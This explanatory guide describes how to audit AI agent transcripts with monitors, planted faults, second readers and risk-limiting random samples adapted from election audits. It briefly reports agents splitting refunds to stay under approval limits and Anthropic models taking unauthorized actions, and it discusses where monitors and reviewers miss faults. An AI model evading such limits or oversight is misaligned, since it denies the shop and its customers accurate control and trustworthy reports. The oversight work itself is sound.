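Ameur and colleagues introduce the problem with figures from AgentRewardBench on how often three judges accepted runs that experts had labelled successful.

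| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third, including runs cut off at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 84.0% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.6% | 47.7% |

The figures come from an earlier analysis of the benchmark's public data, which Ameur and colleagues neither cite nor reran. They measure whether judges recognise success, so they aren't evidence that judges miss more faults in long transcripts. A judge that accepts only 18% of long successful runs raises a false alarm on the other 82%, but it might catch nearly every long failure because it rejects almost everything. Long runs also tend to involve harder tasks, and Ameur and colleagues don't claim that length alone causes the drop.

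*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) offers more direct evidence that judging gets harder. Its judges choose the better of two transcripts, so they can't do well by rejecting everything. Their accuracy was highest on medium-length transcripts and dropped on the longest ones. The shop should therefore measure catch rates and false-alarm rates separately for short and long transcripts.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

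The most direct way to measure reviewers' accuracy is to mix transcripts with known faults in with real ones. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety company, built 2,904 test transcripts by having a language model insert chosen failures into real coding sessions. A filter then removed implausible transcripts, such as those containing a tool result with no matching tool call. *BabelJudge* (2026) defines nine ways to damage a correct transcript, including changing a value passed to a tool and deleting an intermediate step.

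The shop could plant 10 faults a week, which takes 5 hours of reading. It should also include some transcripts with harmless edits, so that reviewers can't succeed just by spotting signs of editing. Comparing each faulty transcript with its clean original, as Mohammadi did, gives no credit to a reviewer who flags everything. Somebody outside the review team should keep the list of planted transcripts and remove those transcripts before anyone calculates the week's bad rate.

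Suppose reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted faults over ten weeks. The shop can then be 97.5% confident that their catch rate on such faults is at least 82%. If it also uses a risk limit of 2.5% for the weekly sample, the two risks add up to 5%, and 490 clean reads rule out a bad rate of 0.91% or higher. Those reads and the week's 10 planted transcripts take 250 hours.

A catch rate measured with planted faults covers only the kinds of fault that the shop planted. If reviewers catch 95% of split refunds but 20% of invented promises, the average depends on how many of each the shop planted. The shop should either make a separate claim for each kind or use the lowest catch rate for all of them. It also has to update the planted faults as its agents improve, since the failures of stronger agents may be more convincing.

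### Second readers and shorter sessions

A second reviewer can read a random subset of transcripts without seeing the first reviewer's verdicts. Li reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of the 84 AgentRewardBench test transcripts that both had labelled, which means they disagreed on about one in nine. A team trying to measure a bad rate of 1% has to resolve disagreements that are this common.

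The shop can also use double reading to estimate the first reviewer's catch rate, by taking the bad transcripts the second reviewer found and calculating the share that the first reviewer also found. A random sample of 30 transcripts will usually contain no bad ones, so the shop should also double-read some flagged transcripts.

The estimated catch rate will probably be too high, because both reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that testers refused, which suggests a catch rate of 96%, but its actual rate was 89%. An estimate based only on what the testers and auto mode caught would put the number of dangerous commands at 978, when there were 1,053. Planted faults avoid this problem because the shop knows how many it planted.

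The drop from 17% to 5% in the same experiment is a reason to keep review sessions short. It doesn't show how short, since answering 50 prompts is very different from reading 50 transcripts. But a reviewer who checks every step of a 50-step transcript also makes 50 small decisions in a row. The shop can spread planted faults evenly through the day and see when reviewers start to miss more of them. It should also shuffle the reading order, so that tired reviewers don't get all the long transcripts.

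Even with these measures, the shop will know its catch rate only roughly, so it should publish results for several possible rates. After 500 clean reads, it could report that the sample rules out a bad rate of 0.66% if reviewers catch 90% of bad transcripts, 0.85% if they catch 70%, and 1.2% if they catch half. It should also report the lowest catch rate at which its claim holds. For example, the claim that fewer than 1% of transcripts were bad holds at the 5% risk limit if reviewers catch at least 60% of the bad ones they read.

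## A worked audit of one week's transcripts

The shop's agents have produced 10,000 transcripts this week, and a fairly strict monitor has flagged 200 of them. Reviewers have 250 hours. They will read all 200 flagged transcripts, which takes 100 hours, and a random 299 of the 9,800 unflagged ones, which takes 149.5 hours. The remaining half hour is too little for planted faults or a panel on disputed cases, so a real shop would want at least 50 more hours.

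### The plan comes first

Before the week starts, the shop writes down what it will check and how it will respond to each possible result. The second part is easy to leave out. Australian law requires the electoral commission to compare samples of paper Senate ballots with their digital records and to publish its method before polling day. But *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (Blom, Stark and colleagues, 2022) points out that the law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or a response to a high one.

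Without a tolerance, the same result can mean opposite things. In their example, 30 errors in 5,000 ballots put the error rate between 0.41% and 0.86%. That rate would be reassuring in New South Wales, where the smallest change they could find that would alter the 2022 election outcome was 1.19% of votes, but alarming in Victoria, where it was 0.24%.

They advise the commission to publish in advance how it will produce the random seed, how the seed selects ballots, how staff record errors, how they calculate the bounds, and what happens if the error rate is high. The shop's plan should include all of these, plus its tolerance, its risk limit and the catch rate it assumes.

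### From sealed logs to a verdict

1. On Friday evening, the shop closes the list of transcripts, checks it against the payment provider's refunds and seals every log.
2. The monitor scores all 10,000 transcripts, and the shop seals the flags as well.
3. Somebody rolls dice in front of witnesses to get the seed.
4. A published program uses the seed to pick 299 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts.
5. Reviewers get those 299 and the 200 flagged transcripts in one shuffled pile, with no sign of which are which.
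6. Once all 299 have a verdict, the shop applies the rule in its plan.
7. It does whatever the plan requires for that result and publishes an audit statement.

Two recent systems for auditing agents do more than seal logs on a Friday. *AUDITA* (2026) cryptographically signs each message as an agent sends it, and seals messages in batches with Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) records the environment before and after each run, and hides the audit's rules from the agents until the run is over.

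Choosing the seed takes little equipment. When officials in Merced County, California, audited two city contests in 2011, each of the four people in the room contributed two digits to the seed, as Lindeman and Stark (2012) report in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. The officials had already posted the software's reading of every ballot on a website, so anyone could check that it didn't change during the audit.

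Shuffling the pile in step 5 matters because a reviewer who knows that the monitor cleared a transcript will probably read it less carefully. If the reviewer is a model, it shouldn't be the one that did the monitoring. Blom and colleagues rule out reusing any part of the original scanning system in an audit, since a fault in it would cause the same error in both the scan and the audit.

Reviewers can sort the sample for convenience, for example by type of complaint, but they have to finish it before anyone decides whether to stop. Lindeman and Stark note that otherwise the result is biased towards whatever comes early in the sorted order.

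### If the random sample is clean

Suppose 40 of the 200 flagged transcripts are bad and all 299 randomly chosen ones are clean. At the 5% risk limit, the audit rules out 98 or more bad transcripts among the 9,800 that the monitor didn't flag.

This doesn't support the claim that fewer than 1% of the whole week's transcripts were bad, because the 40 known cases and up to 97 undiscovered ones could total 137. To support that claim, the shop would have to rule out 60 or more bad transcripts among the unflagged ones, which takes 488 clean reads and brings the total to 344 hours. The shop can say that fewer than 1% of the transcripts its monitor cleared were bad, and that it has dealt with the 40 it found.

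These figures assume perfect reviewers. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the bad transcripts they read, the same clean sample rules out only 123 or more bad transcripts. They would also probably have missed about 10 bad transcripts in the flagged pile. Getting the bound back down to 98 would take 373 clean reads, or 186.5 hours, on top of the 100 hours for the flagged pile.

### One find, or five

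With the same 299 reads, the results could be much less comfortable:

| Bad transcripts in the random 299 | Best estimate among the 9,800 | Ruled out, perfect reviewers | Ruled out, 80% catch rate | All-clean plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98 or more | 123 or more | pass |
| 1 | 33 | 155 or more | 194 or more | no pass |
| 5 | 164 | 342 or more | 427 or more | no pass |

The shop can publish these bounds whatever it finds, as long as it fixed the sample at 299 and stops there.

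Finding one bad transcript in the sample isn't unusual in a good week. If only 20 of the unflagged transcripts are bad, the sample includes exactly one of them about a third of the time, so a team that uses the all-clean plan should expect to use its fallback fairly often.

Merced's officials needed 178 matching ballots to confirm the result at a 10% risk limit, but drew 198 to allow for one small error in each direction. All 198 matched. They would have needed 230 to allow for one error that favoured the reported winner with no error to offset it.

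Finding five bad transcripts is much harder to explain as bad luck. If the week had 20 bad unflagged transcripts, about 0.04% of samples would contain five or more of them. But finding five doesn't prove that the week is over the tolerance, because a week at exactly 1% produces five or more about 18% of the time.

Blom and colleagues classify a result as low enough, too high or inconclusive by comparing the whole confidence interval with the limit. For five finds, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 3.9%. That includes the 1% limit, so the result is inconclusive by this rule, and it would take eight finds to put the whole interval above 1%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also allows for an inconclusive result. Its method keeps two running scores, one against the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes and one against the hypothesis that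 the auditor will find one, and sometimes neither score gets high enough to decide.

After finding five bad transcripts, the shop should look for what they have in common rather than spend weeks proving that the rate is above 1%. Blom and colleagues suggest the same for ballots, since a high error rate might come from one poor scanner. If four of the five come from a new version of the agent, the shop knows to fix that version.

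### Which plan breaks the budget

The sequential rule with a reference rate of 0.2% still allows a pass after reviewers find a bad transcript, but it requires 373 clean reviews, plus about 200 more for each bad transcript. The hours below include the 100 spent on flagged transcripts.

| Bad transcripts found | All-clean plan | Sequential rule: random reads | Sequential rule: total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
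| 0 | passes in 249.5 hours | 373 | 286.5 |
| 1 | cannot pass | 574 | 387 |
| 5 | cannot pass | 1,378 | 789 |

The sequential rule exceeds the budget in all three cases. Even with a perfect sample, the score is only 11 after 299 reads, and the shop needs another 37 hours from next week to reach 20. The shop has to choose a plan before the first review. It should choose the all-clean plan if its fallback is not a burden, and the sequential rule if it can reliably carry hours over from one week to the next.

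A shop that wants a second chance can plan two rounds of sampling. Blom and colleagues suggest dividing the allowed error between the rounds, which would give each a risk limit of 2.5%. The shop would pass after 368 clean reads, or after 555 reads with at most one bad. This is simple to calculate, but the second round brings the total to 377.5 hours. It also requires more reads than the exact two-stage plan described earlier, which stops at 497.

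### What escalation means in practice

The first option is to read more. After one find under the sequential rule, the shop needs 275 more clean reads, which would take 137.5 hours, more than half of next week's budget. After five finds, it needs 1,079 more, which would use more than two full weeks' budget. The plan should therefore limit the extra reading. Benaloh and colleagues have election officials set a maximum number of draws in advance and count everything by hand once they reach it. The shop can't read everything, so it should turn to one of the other two options when it reaches its limit.

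One of those is to narrow what the agent may do, as Anthropic did when it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This works best when the restriction targets the specific fault. If the one bad transcript showed a split refund, the shop can have its payment server hold any second refund on an order until a manager approves it. That affects few customers, and it also prevents split refunds that reviewers would have missed.

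The last option is a pause. For several weeks in 2026, Anthropic stopped the higher-risk training environments (simulated tasks) for its unreleased models while it built a live monitor for those environments. Most then resumed, but some stayed off until someone could review them manually. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also paused some model work over safety concerns.

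Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its production training environments for about a month that April. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated each one only after fixing it. A clear condition for restarting, like this one, stops a pause from ending just because people are tired of it. The shop would struggle to handle 10,000 complaints without agents, so it might pause only the newest version of the agent, or pause agents only on the type of complaint where it found the faults.

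### A separate claim about high-stakes steps

Reading whole transcripts is a weak test of any single kind of step. Suppose the shop counts every refund and account change as high-stakes, and the 9,800 unflagged transcripts contain 5,000 such steps. The 299 randomly chosen transcripts would include only about 150 of them, and a reviewer reading for the overall story may skim some of those.

The shop can list the 5,000 steps and sample directly from the list. Its second claim is that fewer than 50 of these steps, or 1%, broke a rule. It should leave out steps from flagged transcripts, which reviewers are reading in full. Otherwise, bad refunds that the shop has already found and reversed could make the step sample fail.

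The list should include refunds of every size, because a list of only those above $100 would leave out both halves of the lamp refund. A 3-minute step check can then catch a split refund if the orientation sheet shows the order's running total.

### Splitting the risk limit

The shop publishes the two claims separately, so one can hold even if the other fails. To keep the chance of any false claim at 5%, it divides that risk limit between them, for example 4% for transcripts and 1% for steps.

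The method adds the two audits' error rates. In 100 weeks where both claims are false, the transcript audit would wrongly pass at most four weeks on average, and the step audit at most one. Together they would make errors in at most five weeks on average, and in fewer if some of their errors fall in the same week. Both claims therefore hold together with 95% confidence, whether or not the two audits are independent.

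The two errors almost certainly aren't independent, since the same agents wrote the transcripts and the same reviewers judged them. Allowing for dependence raises the bound on the total risk only slightly, from 4.96% (1 − 0.96 × 0.99) to 5%.

Assuming independence can cause serious problems elsewhere, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) found. The researchers ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they failed together on 90% of the missions where either failed. Suppose the shop had two monitors that each missed 10% of faults and overlapped to the same degree. About 9.5% of faults would get past both, but multiplying their miss rates would give only 1%.

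How the shop splits the 5% affects the cost, because a whole read takes ten times as long as a step check. With a tolerance of 1% for both claims, the options are:

| Risk limit for transcripts | Risk limit for steps | Clean reads | Clean step checks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.5% | 309 | 528 | 180.9 |
| 4% | 1% | 321 | 459 | 183.5 |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 368 | 368 | 202.4 |
| 1% | 4% | 459 | 321 | 245.6 |

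When the tolerances are equal, the split that needs the least review time is proportional to how long one review of each kind takes, here ten to one. The 4% and 1% split is close to that and takes 19 hours less than an equal split.

With the flagged transcripts, the total is still 283.5 hours. To stay within 250 hours, the shop could plan for 254 random reads instead of 321. If all 254 were clean, it could rule out 124 or more bad unflagged transcripts at the 4% limit. This is a weaker claim than the 98 or more that 321 clean reads would rule out, and the shop has to choose the smaller sample size before it draws the sample.

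The same rule covers a shop with several agents. When Ameur and colleagues monitor several agents at once, they divide the allowed error equally among them. With five agents, each would get a risk limit of 1% and need 459 clean reads. The total would be 2,295, far more than this shop can read.

The shop doesn't need this splitting if it passes the week only when both claims pass. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) explains that when election officials audit two groups of ballots separately, the limits they need also depend on what the rules require after one group fails. This is another reason to write down in advance how the shop will respond if a claim fails.

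### Signs of a failing audit

An audit can follow most of the procedure and still mean very little. These are the signs to look for:

- **Reviewers choose what is convenient.** Suppose 10% of unflagged transcripts are very long and contain half of the bad ones. If busy reviewers replace every long transcript with a shorter one, a week with 98 bad unflagged transcripts passes 19% of the time instead of 5%.
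- **The rules change after a find.** Somebody argues that a manager would have approved the refund anyway, and the bad transcript becomes an acceptable one. If the shop explains away half of its single finds like this, a week at exactly 1% passes 12% of the time.
- **Steps from one transcript count as independent.** A reviewer checks about ten steps in each of 46 transcripts and reports 459 clean steps. If the steps in a transcript tend to be all good or all bad, this is worth only 46 draws, and at a 1% risk limit it rules out a bad rate of 9.5%, not 1%. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, eight equally good systems did 10 tasks from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a method that allowed for the grouping.
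- **"No alerts" becomes "no faults".** Even after a clean sample, the monitor may have caught only 40 of 137 bad transcripts, or 29%.
- **Reviewers dismiss flags too easily.** Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes written off correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. This is another reason to give some flagged transcripts a second reader.

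The first three are hard to detect from a finished report, because the totals look normal. An outsider needs the sealed list, the seed and the original plan to check that the reviewers read the randomly selected transcripts and judged them by the rules they started with.

### The audit statement

A statement should stick to what reviewers could establish from the records. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In September, after a closer investigation, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The shop can report that an agent paid two refunds of $70 without approval, but it usually can't tell from a transcript whether the agent was trying to avoid the limit.

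This template is filled in for the simplest version of the audit, with one claim and no finds in the random sample.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population | the 9,800 transcripts from this week that the monitor did not flag |
| Unit | one whole transcript, bad if it breaks any written rule |
| Tolerance | 1.25%, or 123 transcripts |
| Risk limit | 5% |
| Assumed catch rate | 80% |
| Result | 299 drawn at random, none bad: pass |
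| Outside the claim | 200 flagged transcripts, all read: 40 found bad and corrected |

The tolerance is 1.25% because 299 clean reads support that figure at an 80% catch rate. A team that adds the step claim should give it a separate column with its own risk limit.

*Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) offers a good model for the sentence that most people will read. Its election method supports the claim that either the outcome is correct or something happened that had no more than a stated probability. The shop's version would be: "Either fewer than 123 of this week's 9,800 unflagged transcripts broke a rule, or we drew a lucky sample that had at most a 5% chance of occurring. This assumes that our reviewers recognise at least 80% of the bad transcripts they read."

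If the sample had contained one bad transcript, the statement would read: "We found one bad transcript in a random sample of 299, so this week did not pass the audit. Any second refund on the same order will need a manager's approval until a later week passes the audit."
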